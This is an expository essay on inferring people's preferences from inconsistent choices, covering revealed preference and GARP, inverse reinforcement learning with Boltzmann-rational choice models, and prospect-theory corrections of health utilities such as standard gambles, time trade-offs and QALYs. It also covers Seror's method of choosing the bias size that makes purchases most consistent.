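# Inferring what people want from choices that are not rational, by inverse reinforcement learning and by correction toward consistency

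## Choices, utilities and the models that connect them

Economics, decision analysis and machine learning share the problem of working out what people want from what they choose. An observer sees someone pick one option over another and tries to infer a welfare ranking, an ordering of the options by how good they are for that person. The observer can't copy this ranking straight from the choices, because people don't always pick what is best for them, and their departures follow patterns. The observer therefore first needs a choice model, an assumed rule that turns a person's values and beliefs into behaviour. Any conclusion about the values depends partly on that rule.

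Suppose a woman orders snacks through a shopping assistant. On Monday she asks for an apple for the following Monday, but when that day comes she asks for a chocolate bar instead. The assistant now has two conflicting choices on record for the same snack, and it has to determine which one to follow when it orders for next week.

People often choose one thing in advance and another when the time comes. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam a free snack, either fruit (apples and bananas) or something unhealthy (chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts). Each person named the snack they would want in a week's time, and a week later they could choose again. The researchers timed each visit for either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, so the four groups differed in how hungry they were at each choice. Among those who had asked for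 fruit, between 62% and 82% switched to an unhealthy snack, depending on the group. Among those who had asked for an unhealthy snack, at most 8% switched to fruit. Random changes of mind would have produced switches in both directions.

### Consistent choices and the utility behind them

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying preferences through purchases alone. A shopper who buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. If her purchases rank A at or above B and B at or above C, then together they rank A at or above C. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of purchases ranks A at or above B, she never buys B when A would have cost strictly less than she spent.

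A shopper can break the rule with two purchases. In the first week, apples cost $1 and chocolate bars $2, and she spends $10 on two apples and four bars. The next week the prices swap, and she spends $10 on four apples and two bars. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost her only $8. Because she passed over the cheaper basket both times, her choices rank each basket strictly above the other, and no utility function that rises with quantity can fit them.

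Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function that every purchase maximises within its budget. Economists can construct this function by solving a system of linear inequalities, one for each pair of purchases. Real shoppers often violate GARP slightly, so economists use a consistency index, scored from 0 to 1, to measure how close their choices come to fitting a single utility function.

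Afriat's result concerns only consistency. Someone who buys cigarettes with perfect regularity passes the test, whether or not she wishes she could stop. The test also depends on how the observer describes the options. The observer could remove the snack reversal by treating "an apple chosen a week early" and "an apple chosen on the spot" as different goods. But this method can reconcile any pair of conflicting choices, so if the observer uses it freely, the data no longer constrain anything.

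Choices under risk call for a stronger standard. Under expected utility, the value of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

The main condition behind this formula is independence. If a person prefers gamble L to gamble M, she should still prefer L when chance decides whether she gets to play, as long as the alternative to playing is the same for both. Suppose she chooses first between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second pair is the first pair with a 25% chance of getting to play, so independence requires the same choice in both. Many people take the certain $3,000 in the first pair and the chance of $4,000 in the second. No utility function allows both choices because, with u(0) set to zero, the first requires u(3,000)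 to be greater than 0.8·u(4,000) and the second requires it to be less.

Decision analysts mostly treat expected utility as a normative standard, a rule to hold choices to, and accept that it describes people badly.

### Choices in sequence, and inverse reinforcement learning

Machine learning deals largely with sequences of choices in which each step changes what is possible at the next. The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function r(s, a) that assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. For a commuter, the state might be a junction and the traffic around it, the action might be a turn, and the reward might depend on minutes lost and annoyance avoided. Reward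 plays the role that utility plays in economics. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) posed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They noted that many reward functions make the same policy optimal, and suggested heuristics for choosing one, such as preferring the reward function that most sharply distinguishes the observed policy from other policies.

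The word "optimal" carries a lot of weight in that definition. Taken strictly, it means that a single slip by the person would rule out her true reward function. Later work therefore replaced "the person takes the best action" with "the person takes better actions more often". The most common version is the Boltzmann formula, in which the probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(β·r(a)) / Σ exp(β·r(b)),

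where the sum runs over every available option b. The number β sets how sharply choice responds to value. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best. Researchers call a chooser of this kind Boltzmann-rational.

With two options the formula is easy to invert. Divide P(a) by P(b), and the sums cancel. Take the logarithm, and what remains is

r(a) − r(b) = (1/β) · ln(P(a)/P(b)).

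If someone takes the apple 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, and with β = 1 the apple's reward is higher than the alternative's by ln 4, or about 1.39. With β = 2 the difference is half that. Choice frequencies alone do not determine the scale of the rewards, and adding the same constant to both rewards would not change the frequencies.

The Amsterdam data show how much this inversion depends on untested assumptions. One group of 50 people made both choices just after lunch, so their hunger was about the same each time. When they chose in advance, 74% asked for fruit. On the day, about 30% took it, a figure calculated from the published switching rates. If we model the group as one Boltzmann-rational chooser with β = 1, the utility of fruit is about 1.05 higher than that of the alternative in the first set of choices and about 0.85 lower in the second. The formula fits each set perfectly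 but gives opposite rankings.

When choices come in a sequence, the formula replaces r(a) with the long-run value Q(s, a), which is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of the states it is likely to lead to. Log-odds then give differences in Q, so to recover r the observer must also know, or assume, what the person expects to happen next and how heavily she discounts future rewards.

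A widely used version of the method works in a loop:

1. Guess a reward function, typically a weighted sum of features such as minutes, distance and tolls.

2. Compute the policy that a Boltzmann-rational traveller with those weights would follow, and how much of each feature that policy accumulates on average.

3. Compare the totals with those of the real trips and adjust the weights. If real drivers pay less in tolls than the simulated ones, tolls must be more unpleasant than the guess allowed.

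The loop stops when the totals match, and the weights at that point also make the observed choices as probable as possible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that Ziebart and colleagues applied the approach to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths they had held back for testing.

Econometricians had already derived the same formula. Daniel McFadden worked it out for one-off choices in the 1970s, and John Rust extended it to sequences in 1987, in what economists call dynamic discrete choice. The mathematics is almost identical, but economists explain the randomness differently. They assume that the person makes no mistakes and that every option has a little extra value on the day (because of a mood or an errand on the way, for example) that she can see and the analyst can't. If those extras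 follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, her perfectly rational choices look Boltzmann-distributed to the analyst. In machine learning, Ramachandran and Amir used the formula in 2007 to compute a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer, and Rawat and Rust interpret the randomness in that version as error in optimising.

Both accounts predict the same choice frequencies, so the difference between them hardly matters for forecasting, but it matters a good deal for welfare. If someone takes the chocolate one time in five, she was right to take it each time on the economists' account, but mistaken on the other.

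### Three models of how people depart from the standard

Boltzmann noise makes people's choices erratic but not systematically biased, because whatever β is, the best option remains the one they pick most often. A descriptive model aims to fit what people do, including their systematic departures from rationality, usually with one or more bias parameters, which are numbers that set the size of each departure. Three such models matter most for what follows.

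Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 as an account of choice under risk. It changes expected utility in three places. People value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the status quo, and not as final levels of wealth. Losses count for more than gains of the same size. And people respond to a distorted version of the probabilities. In a standard form, the value of a gamble is the sum of w(p)·v(x) over its outcomes, with

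v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ·(−x)^α for losses,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Here x is the distance from the reference point, λ above 1 is loss aversion, α below 1 makes sensitivity fade as amounts grow, and γ below 1 inflates small probabilities and deflates large ones. (A later version applies the weights to the ranking of outcomes. That makes no difference for gambles with a single prize, or with one gain and one loss.)

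The formula accounts for the two pairs of gambles that expected utility could not explain. With γ = 0.6 and, for simplicity, α = 1, an 80% chance gets a weight of about 0.60, a 25% chance about 0.29, a 20% chance about 0.26 and certainty exactly 1. In the first pair, the gamble is worth about 2,400, less than the sure 3,000. In the second, the $4,000 gamble is worth about 1,040 and the $3,000 gamble about 870, so the preference reverses, as it does in people. Loss aversion with λ = 2 leads a person to turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, because the loss weighs as much as a gain of $200 would. An observer who assumed expected utility would have to attribute that refusal to a sharply curved utility function for money.

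Hyperbolic discounting deals with time. Under the standard exponential rule, a reward u that arrives after a delay D is worth δ^D·u today. The relative value of two dated rewards then depends only on the gap between them, so a plan made today still looks right tomorrow. The hyperbolic rule replaces this with u/(1 + k·D), where a larger k means more impatience. Value drops steeply over the first stretch of delay and slowly afterwards, which lets a small, early reward overtake a larger, later one as it gets close. A simpler variant keeps the exponential rule and adds one extra discount on everything that is not immediate:

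U = u₀ + b·(δ·u₁ + δ²·u₂ + …).

(Economists usually write β for this b, a letter that the Boltzmann formula has already taken.)

Read and van Leeuwen use that variant to explain the snacks. Suppose the apple gives 25 units of value in the period when it arrives and 200 in the next, and the chocolate gives 100 in each. Let b be 0.5 and ignore other discounting. On the day, the apple is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the chocolate 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150. One period earlier, all the value lies in the future and is halved, so the apple is worth 112.5 and the chocolate 100. The choice reverses even though the reward function stays the same. Removing the bias means setting b to 1, which gives 225 for the apple and 200 for the chocolate.

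That last step assumes that b is a mistake and not part of what the person wants, and we can't establish that from the arithmetic. The experiment offers some evidence. People who were equally hungry on both occasions also switched, though they could have predicted what they would want from what they already wanted. Read and van Leeuwen conclude that these people did not mispredict their desires. They compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, and who are willing to ask for self-control from their future selves but not from their present ones. It is hard to say whether the present or the future self has the real preference.

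Limited attention is the third departure: people choose well among the options they notice and fail to notice some. If m(a) is the chance that a person notices option a, and she takes the best of whatever she has noticed, then

P(a) = m(a) × the product of (1 − m(b)) over every option b that she likes better than a.

She might always prefer the apple but notice it on only 40% of visits, while always noticing the chocolate beside the till. She would then buy chocolate 60% of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula, those frequencies imply that chocolate's utility is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.4, which reverses her actual ranking. In a related model, which Rawat and Rust credit to Matějka and McKay, people decide how much costly information to gather before they choose, and their choice probabilities again take the Boltzmann form. So a good fit to that formula is weak evidence about which process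 produced the choices.

### Predicting, imitating and ranking

Researchers infer values from choices for different purposes, which are easily confused. One is to predict what people will choose. Another is to imitate them by building a system that acts as they would. A third is to say which outcomes are better for them.

With enough data on past behaviour, it is possible to predict what people will do under familiar conditions without a theory of preference. A program can also learn to copy the action that usually follows each situation without assuming that the action was any good. Reward functions are useful when conditions change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has been very high for so long that there is little data on how people would behave under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then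 simulated alternatives. They found that a lower car tax with a higher petrol tax would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. The emissions forecast is a claim about behaviour, while the finding that most citizens would be better off is a claim about welfare and assumes that Danish drivers choose what is best for them.

The same gap appears in what Rawat and Rust believe to be the largest published use of IRL so far. Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, covering trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. This is clearly a success at prediction and imitation, but it doesn't answer the welfare question. A cyclist who avoids a quiet lane because she dislikes it produces the same data as one who has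 never heard of it, and a reward function fitted to that data will give the lane a low value for both. That probably does little harm in navigation, where anyone can ignore a suggested turn, but it would matter more in a system that chose someone's pension.

Ferreira (2022), in *Which choices merit deference?*, uses the snack case to show how much judgments about welfare depend on the rule for interpreting choices. Norah chooses an apple a week ahead but a Snickers on the day. If only choices that stay the same across contexts count, her choices do not rank the two snacks. If only deliberate choices count, and there is evidence that having food close at hand triggers impulse, the apple is better for her. Ferreira would ask Norah which choice she would want herself to repeat, and would accept her answer even if it was the Snickers.

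In a survey, Benjamin and colleagues put hypothetical choices to 929 people and asked both which option they thought they would choose and which they would want themselves to choose. The two answers differed in 28% of 7,302 pairs, so even a perfect predictor of what people think they would choose would often be wrong about what they would want themselves to choose.

Researchers have taken three positions on what to do about this. Many decision analysts and behavioural economists favour correction. They use a descriptive model to estimate the effect of each bias and remove it from the data, until what remains meets a normative standard such as expected utility. Some machine learning researchers build the departures from rationality into the choice model and use IRL to find the reward function that best explains the behaviour given those departures. A number of economists and philosophers hold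 that there may be no latent preference (a single consistent ranking) behind inconsistent choices, in which case neither method has anything to recover.

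## Correcting stated utilities with prospect theory

Decision analysts have often used expected utility theory both to find out a person's utilities and to advise her which option to take, given those utilities and the odds. The case for correction rests on separating these two tasks. To find out her utilities, an analyst asks her to choose between options, often gambles. Expected utility may be the right theory for advice, but it poorly describes how people answer questions about gambles. An analyst who uses it for both tasks will misread the answers and base the advice on the wrong utilities, even if the calculations are correct.

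Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, turned this separation into a procedure. They use prospect theory to infer the utilities that would have produced a person's answers, then put these utilities into an ordinary expected-utility calculation. The analyst therefore accounts for loss aversion and distorted probabilities when interpreting the answers, but leaves them out of the advice. They would rather deal with biases in an interactive session, where people can revise their answers, and offer the procedure for cases where no such session is possible, as in a large survey.

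### Two questions that should have one answer

Analysts mostly measure utilities under risk in one of two ways. Suppose the outcomes run from $0, with a utility of 0, to $1,000, with a utility of 1. In the certainty-equivalence method, the analyst fixes a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $1,000, and asks what sure sum would be just as good. In the probability-equivalence method, the analyst fixes the sure sum and asks what chance of $1,000 would be just as good. Under expected utility, the two methods must give the same utilities. If a woman says $420 is as good as a 50% chance of $1,000, then $420 has a utility of 0.5 for her. If the analyst later asks her what chance of $1,000 is as good as $420, she should say 50%.

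In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) ran this test in four experiments, asking the same people for one kind of judgement first and the linked one later. Probability equivalence gave systematically higher utilities. Probability weighting alone can't explain this gap, because people who distort probabilities give a 50% chance the same weight both times and so should still pass the test.

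Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's explanation adds loss aversion, which affects one question more than the other. When people name a sure sum, they seem to take the worst outcome as their reference point, so no outcome counts as a loss. When the analyst fixes the sure sum, they treat it as already theirs. The gamble then becomes a chance to gain $580 or lose $420, and the possible loss makes them demand better odds.

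The sizes of the biases can come from Tversky and Kahneman, who in 1992 estimated median values of γ = 0.61 for gains, γ = 0.69 for losses and λ = 2.25. Take a woman with those parameters whose utility for money is a straight line, so that $420 has a true utility of 0.42. In the certainty-equivalence question, she gives the 50% chance a weight of 0.42 and names $420. An analyst who assumes expected utility records a utility of 0.50 for that sum. In the probability-equivalence question, she is indifferent when

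w⁺(p) × 0.58 = 2.25 × w⁻(1 − p) × 0.42,

where w⁺ and w⁻ are her weighting functions for gains and losses. This holds at p = 0.70, so the analyst records 0.70. The two methods give different utilities for the same sum, and both are too high. If the analyst reads the answers with prospect theory instead, both give 0.42.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker tested this by analyzing real answers from 48 people. Each person answered five questions of each kind, with some starting with one method and some with the other. Bleichrodt and colleagues found that the correction removed the discrepancies between the two methods, even though it used Tversky and Kahneman's published values and no estimates of the participants' own biases.

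### Correcting a standard gamble

Health is the main area of applied decision analysis. A health service that compares treatments needs to score how good each state of health is, with 1 for full health and 0 for death. Multiplying that score by the years a person spends in the state gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which many health economists use to measure the benefit of a treatment.

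One way to get the number is the standard gamble, which is probability equivalence applied to health. An analyst asks a woman with chronic back pain to imagine a treatment that either restores her to full health for the rest of her life, with probability p, or kills her at once. The analyst varies p until she can't decide between the treatment and her present state. Under expected utility, the utility U of living with back pain is then

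U = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If the highest risk of death she would accept is 15%, U is 0.85.

Prospect theory leads to a different formula. Take the back pain as her reference point and measure gains and losses in units of utility. A cure is then a gain of 1 − U, death is a loss of U, and staying as she is counts as zero. She is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w⁺(p)·(1 − U) = λ·w⁻(1 − p)·U.

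Moving every term with U to one side gives

w⁺(p) = U·[w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)],

and dividing by the bracket gives the correction:

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)).

If a person does not distort probabilities and weighs losses and gains equally, the denominator is p + (1 − p) = 1, so the formula returns p, as under expected utility.

For the woman who stated 0.85, with Tversky and Kahneman's values, the calculation has four steps:

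1. The weight of the 85% chance of a cure is 0.85^0.61 / (0.85^0.61 + 0.15^0.61)^(1/0.61) = 0.906 / 1.385 = 0.654.

2. The weight of the 15% chance of death is 0.15^0.69 / (0.15^0.69 + 0.85^0.69)^(1/0.69) = 0.270 / 1.246 = 0.217.

3. Loss aversion multiplies the second weight by 2.25, which gives 0.488.

4. The corrected utility is 0.654 / (0.654 + 0.488), or about 0.57.

The corrected utility is lower because she treated a 15% chance of death as nearly 22% and weighed the loss more than twice as heavily as a gain of the same size. She accepted the gamble anyway, so her back pain must be worse than a utility of 0.85 implies.

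With the same parameters, a stated utility of 0.50 becomes 0.29, 0.95 becomes 0.76 and 0.99 becomes 0.91. The formula is steep near the top of the scale, where answers about mild conditions tend to fall. If a person wavers between accepting a 1% and a 5% risk of death, her stated utility varies by 0.04 and her corrected utility by 0.15. Correction therefore magnifies the effect of any carelessness in answers about mild conditions.

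The correction can also lead to uncomfortable advice. Suppose a surgeon offers this woman an operation with a 25% risk of death and a full cure otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.75. An analyst using her stated utility of 0.85 would advise against the operation, but one using the corrected 0.57 would recommend it, and would do so at any risk below 43%. Yet she has said, about exactly this choice, that she would accept no more than 15%. Someone who believes in the correction can answer that she overrated a small risk and overweighted a loss, and that she would accept more risk if she saw this. That may be true, but the formula can't establish it. An interactive session might, which seems to me a good reason for the paper's order of preference.

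### Measuring each person's biases

The other common method in health, the time trade-off, involves no gamble. The analyst asks a person how many years in full health would be as good as a longer life in an impaired state. If the person says six years in full health are as good as ten years with severe pain, the usual calculation gives living with severe pain a utility of 6/10 = 0.6.

Probability weighting can't affect this answer, but loss aversion can, because the person has to give up years of life. Her answer also depends on whether she values distant years as much as near ones. Let g be the share of her remaining life's value that she keeps after the trade, which is 0.6 if all years count equally. She gains (1 − U)·g in quality of life and loses U·(1 − g) in length. Setting the gain equal to λ times the loss gives

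U = g / (g + λ·(1 − g)).

With λ = 2.25, the stated 0.6 becomes 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.40.

Standard gambles usually give higher utilities than time trade-offs for the same health state, so a treatment's measured benefit depends on which question the researchers asked. Han Bleichrodt proposed in 2002 that the biases described by prospect theory explain the difference. Loss aversion raises both utilities, probability weighting affects only the standard gamble, and valuing some years of life more than others affects only the time trade-off.

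Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, were the first to correct both methods for all three at once. They recruited 99 students at the Rotterdam School of Management but left two out of the analysis, because those two would not give up any years of life and the procedure didn't work for them. The students imagined living in perfect health until 50 and then having a disease for their last 20 years. After practising on one health state, they answered both kinds of question about three others.

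In the same session of about 55 minutes, the researchers measured each student's biases without assuming that the utility or weighting functions had any particular mathematical form. To measure utility, they used the trade-off method, which raises one outcome of a gamble until the improvement makes up for a fixed worsening of the other, then repeats this from the new level. Because each step makes up for the same worsening at the same probability, the steps are equal in utility, however the person distorts that probability.

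The researchers measured loss aversion, λ, by comparing the size of the first step up from the reference point with that of the first step down. If gaining four years matters as much to someone as losing two, her λ is 2. To estimate probability weighting, they asked for certainty equivalents at probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and drew straight lines between the results.

The median λ was 2, close to Tversky and Kahneman's figure, but the middle half of the students ranged from 1.00 to 3.52. About 72% were loss averse, 15% were neutral and 13% gave gains more weight than losses. The students distorted probabilities less than the people in Tversky and Kahneman's data did, with a median γ of 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses under the same formula. For gains, 42% of the students had a γ above 1, so they underweighted small probabilities and overweighted large ones, the opposite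 of the usual pattern.

The table gives the average utilities before and after correction with each student's own measurements.

| State of health | Time trade-off, before | Standard gamble, before | Gap | Time trade-off, after | Standard gamble, after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight problems in two areas of life | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.085 | 0.492 | 0.506 | 0.014 |
| Moderate problems walking, slight pain, slight problems with usual activities | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.101 | 0.442 | 0.456 | 0.014 |
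| Severe pain, moderate problems walking and with usual activities, slight problems with self-care | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.128 | 0.279 | 0.319 | 0.039 |

All three gaps were statistically significant before correction, and none was afterwards. This is a better result than one with borrowed parameters, because the researchers estimated the biases from separate questions and did not tune them to make the two methods agree.

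But this result depended on leaving the functions free. When the researchers fitted standard curves to the same students' answers, including the one-parameter weighting formula that turned 0.85 into 0.57, the gaps were 0.102, 0.109 and 0.092, all significant. For the mildest state, the gap was wider than with no correction. The difference seemed to come from the standard gamble, where the fitted weighting curves left the utilities too high to match.

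The corrected numbers are also very low. A utility of 0.49 for slight problems in two areas of life means that about ten years in full health would be as good as twenty years with those problems. The official Dutch value for that state is 0.876, and the students' time trade-off gave 0.665 before correction. Lipman and colleagues attribute much of that gap to their young, healthy sample and to differences in method, but the correction widened it. They call for more research before anyone relies on such values. Another 29 of the 97 students gave at least one state a lower utility than a state that was no better in any respect. Leaving them out did not change the main results, but their answers suggest that many students had only a vague idea of how these mild conditions compared.

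Lipman and colleagues also do not call departures from expected utility irrational. By "bias" they mean the error in measured utilities that results when an analyst interprets the answers with the wrong theory. They want two measurements of the same thing to agree, which only requires prospect theory to describe people's choices well. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker also use the corrected utilities to give advice, so they need expected utility to be the right standard for decisions as well. Someone could accept the formula as a way to measure how bad back pain is and still reject the recommendation to operate.

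### What the correction needs

The corrected utility is sensitive to the source of the formula's bias parameters. With the medians from the Rotterdam students (λ = 2, and γ of 0.92 and 0.84), the stated utility of 0.85 becomes 0.69 instead of 0.57. Published averages are easy to use, but they overcorrect a person who isn't loss averse and undercorrect one who is unusually loss averse. Measuring each person's parameters avoids this but makes the interview much longer.

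Borrowed parameters did worse in a broader test. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) paid 65 economics students in Murcia to attend five sessions at least a week apart, and measured utility by a different method in each. Three of the methods compared a sure outcome with a gamble, and two compared one gamble with another. The students valued two health states over periods of 13, 24 and 38 years.

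In one of the gamble-against-gamble methods, the analyst fixes a 35% chance of living in the impaired state and asks what chance r of full health would be just as good. Death is the alternative in both gambles. Under expected utility, 0.35 × U = r, so the impaired state's utility U is r/0.35. For 24 years in the milder state, the median r was 0.17, which gives a utility of about 0.49. The median answer to the probability-equivalence question for the same state and period was 0.68.

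Applying Tversky and Kahneman's parameters to these two medians, with death as the reference point in the second gamble, lowers the 0.68 to about 0.40 and raises the 0.49 to about 0.70. The disagreement grows from 0.19 to about 0.30 and reverses direction. The 0.49 rises because the weighting formula inflates a 17% chance by much more than a 35% chance. The students apparently didn't inflate small probabilities that much.

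The five methods gave ten pairs to compare for each state and period. Under expected utility with all years counting equally, between six and nine of the ten pairs differed significantly. Under prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, between four and seven did. When the researchers chose the parameters that brought the five methods closest together, the number fell to between one and four, though parameters chosen that way were bound to do better. Bleichrodt and colleagues concluded that prospect theory fitted the data best of the theories they tried, but that no single model explained all of the data.

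Their results also suggest that an analyst might be able to skip the correction by asking only about pairs of gambles. The two methods that compared one gamble with another did not give significantly different utilities under plain expected utility, as long as all years counted equally. The discrepancies came mainly from questions with a sure option. However, two methods tested on one group of students are thin support for a general rule.

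The correction also depends on knowing the person's reference point. The formula for the standard gamble assumes that the woman with back pain compares everything with her present state. If she instead compares everything with full health, staying as she is counts as a loss of 1 − U, and death as a loss of 1. Loss aversion multiplies both losses and cancels out, which leaves U = 1 − w⁻(1 − p), and her stated 0.85 becomes 0.78. If her reference point is death, every other outcome is a gain, U equals w⁺(p), and the result is 0.65. The same answer and bias parameters can therefore give 0.57, 0.65 or 0.78.

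Lipman and colleagues assume that people take the sure, impaired state as their reference point in both the standard gamble and the time trade-off. They cite earlier studies of the standard gamble in which people usually did this, though some seem to have used full health. They know of no such studies for the time trade-off, and rely instead on how the question is usually phrased. They acknowledge that their results depend on this assumption. Prospect theory doesn't explain how people choose a reference point, so it can't help justify the assumption.

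### Keeping loss aversion out of the measurement

Losing one's health may hurt more than regaining it pleases. If so, an analyst who removes loss aversion from people's stated utilities removes part of what they value. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *The Corrective Approach*, accept this possibility but still want to remove loss aversion, because the standard gamble and the time trade-off are supposed to measure how good or bad states of health are. If people also care about avoiding losses, policymakers can account for that openly later, for instance by giving extra weight to treatments that prevent a loss of health.

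They compare this to how health economists handle time. Many evaluations apply a discount rate to future years of life. If the measured utilities also contain each respondent's own discounting, the evaluation discounts the same years twice. The remedy is to remove personal discounting from the utilities and let policymakers choose one rate for everyone. This seems a sensible way to treat loss aversion in public decisions, where someone has to choose a common rule anyway. It is less helpful to the woman deciding about an operation, who has only her own attitude to losses to guide her.

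Correcting utilities can change which treatments look worthwhile. In an example from Lipman and colleagues, a treatment costs €20,000 a year for 30 years and restores people from the middle state in the table to full health. With uncorrected utilities, it costs about €50,600 per QALY by the time trade-off and €68,000 by the standard gamble. With corrected utilities, the figures are about €35,800 and €36,800. The cost per QALY falls because correction lowers the value of the impaired state while full health stays at 1, so the cure appears to add more QALYs.

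The correction lowers the value of treatments that stop people from getting worse. By the uncorrected time trade-off, curing someone in the mildest state is worth 0.335 a year, and preventing a decline from that state to the worst of the three is worth 0.275. After correction, the cure is worth 0.508 and the prevention 0.213. Lipman and colleagues don't know whether the wider gap between full health and the mildest state reflects what people want or is an artefact of a correction that squeezes the other utilities together. Such squeezing could also make the two methods agree for the wrong reason.

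They therefore advised against using corrected utilities in policy until someone has checked them, for example by asking respondents whether the new numbers represent their views. As of 2019, they knew of only one study that had produced a full set of corrected values for a standard classification of health states, and no country had adopted the approach in its guidelines for evaluating treatments.

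## Choosing the bias that makes choices most consistent

To correct utilities with prospect theory, an analyst has to take bias parameters from earlier studies or measure them with extra questions. *Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases* (Seror, 2024) instead estimates the bias from the choices themselves. It assumes that people would choose consistently without bias, and that a bias distorts their choices in a regular way. The analyst tries different sizes of bias, removes each from the data, and keeps the one that leaves the choices most consistent. The normative standard is GARP rather than expected utility. GARP forbids purchases that imply each of two bundles is preferred to the other.

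### Three ways to score inconsistency

Suppose a shopper has $9 to spend on rice and lentils. In the first week, rice costs $1 a kilo and lentils cost $2, and she buys 1 kilo of rice and 4 of lentils. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys 4 kilos of rice and 1 of lentils. Each week she spends the full $9, though the other week's purchase would have cost only $6, so her choices violate GARP.

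The Afriat index measures how far an analyst would have to shrink a consumer's budgets to remove the contradiction. For a number e between 0 and 1, bundle B counts as worse than her purchase A only if B would have cost less than e times what she spent. The index is the largest e that leaves no violation. Here the contradiction remains as long as 9e is more than 6, so the index is 2/3. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* describes a later variant by Hal Varian that lets each budget shrink by a different amount.

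The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with one another. Dropping either of the shopper's purchases leaves one consistent choice out of two, so she scores 1/2. She would get the same score if each of the other bundles had been only a cent cheaper, because the index does not measure the size of a violation.

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) measured violations by the money a trader could make from them. A trader could buy the first bundle for $6 at the second week's prices and sell it to the shopper for $9 at the first week's, making $3. He could make another $3 on the second bundle by swapping the weeks. His total profit is $6 of the $18 she spends, or 1/3. Seror subtracts the largest such share from 1, so a consistent shopper scores 1 and this one scores 2/3.

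A large set of purchases can contain a huge number of violations. Echenique and colleagues suggested taking the mean or median of the money-pump index over all of them, but Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a comment with the same title, showed that both are impractical to compute for large data sets. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) connects the index to utility: it relates the amount a trader can extract to how far the consumer falls short of maximising her utility.

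### Working back to the unbiased choice

Seror's main formula treats each observed choice as a mixture of the choice the person would have made without bias and some default option:

observed choice = m × unbiased choice + (1 − m) × default.

At m = 1 there is no bias. If m is below 1, the person stays too close to the default, which Seror calls inattention. If m is above 1, she exaggerates the contrast with the default and moves too far away from it, which he calls salience thinking. Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

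unbiased choice = default + (observed choice − default) / m.

The analyst computes the corrected choices for each candidate m, scores them with a consistency index, and keeps the m with the highest score. If several values tie, Seror takes the one closest to 1, which is the weakest bias. If the corrected choices are fully consistent, Afriat's theorem implies that some utility function fits them, so the analyst can estimate one without ignoring any violations.

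Suppose the shopper orders through an app that fills her basket each week with $9 worth of the more expensive food, which is 4.5 kilos of lentils in the first week and 4.5 kilos of rice in the second. She adjusts this default, but not by enough. For the first week, the correction gives 1/m kilos of rice and 4.5 − 0.5/m kilos of lentils. For the second week, the two amounts are swapped.

| m | First week, corrected (rice, lentils) | Second week, corrected (rice, lentils) | Afriat index |
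|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 2, 3.5 | 3.5, 2 | 0.83 |
| 1/3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1 |
| 1/6 | 6, 1.5 | 1.5, 6 | 1 |
| 1/9 | 9, 0 | 0, 9 | 1 |

At the first week's prices, the second corrected bundle costs 4.5 + 1.5/m dollars. Her choices contradict each other only if this is less than $9, which requires m to be above 1/3. Values of m below 1/9 would require her to buy a negative amount of lentils. Every m from 1/9 to 1/3 therefore makes her choices perfectly consistent.

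These values imply very different preferences. If m = 1/3, she wants equal amounts of the two foods at either set of prices, but if m = 1/9, she wants only the cheaper one. In the first week, $9 buys either 3 kilos of each food or 9 kilos of rice, and she would choose the mixture under the first correction and the rice under the second.

Seror's rule for ties would select 1/3. The rule is a reasonable way to avoid correcting more than necessary, but nothing in the consumer's purchases favours that value. Observing her choices under more budgets would narrow the range of m, but still couldn't show that she had a bias of this form. This is part of the general difficulty of separating bias from preference.

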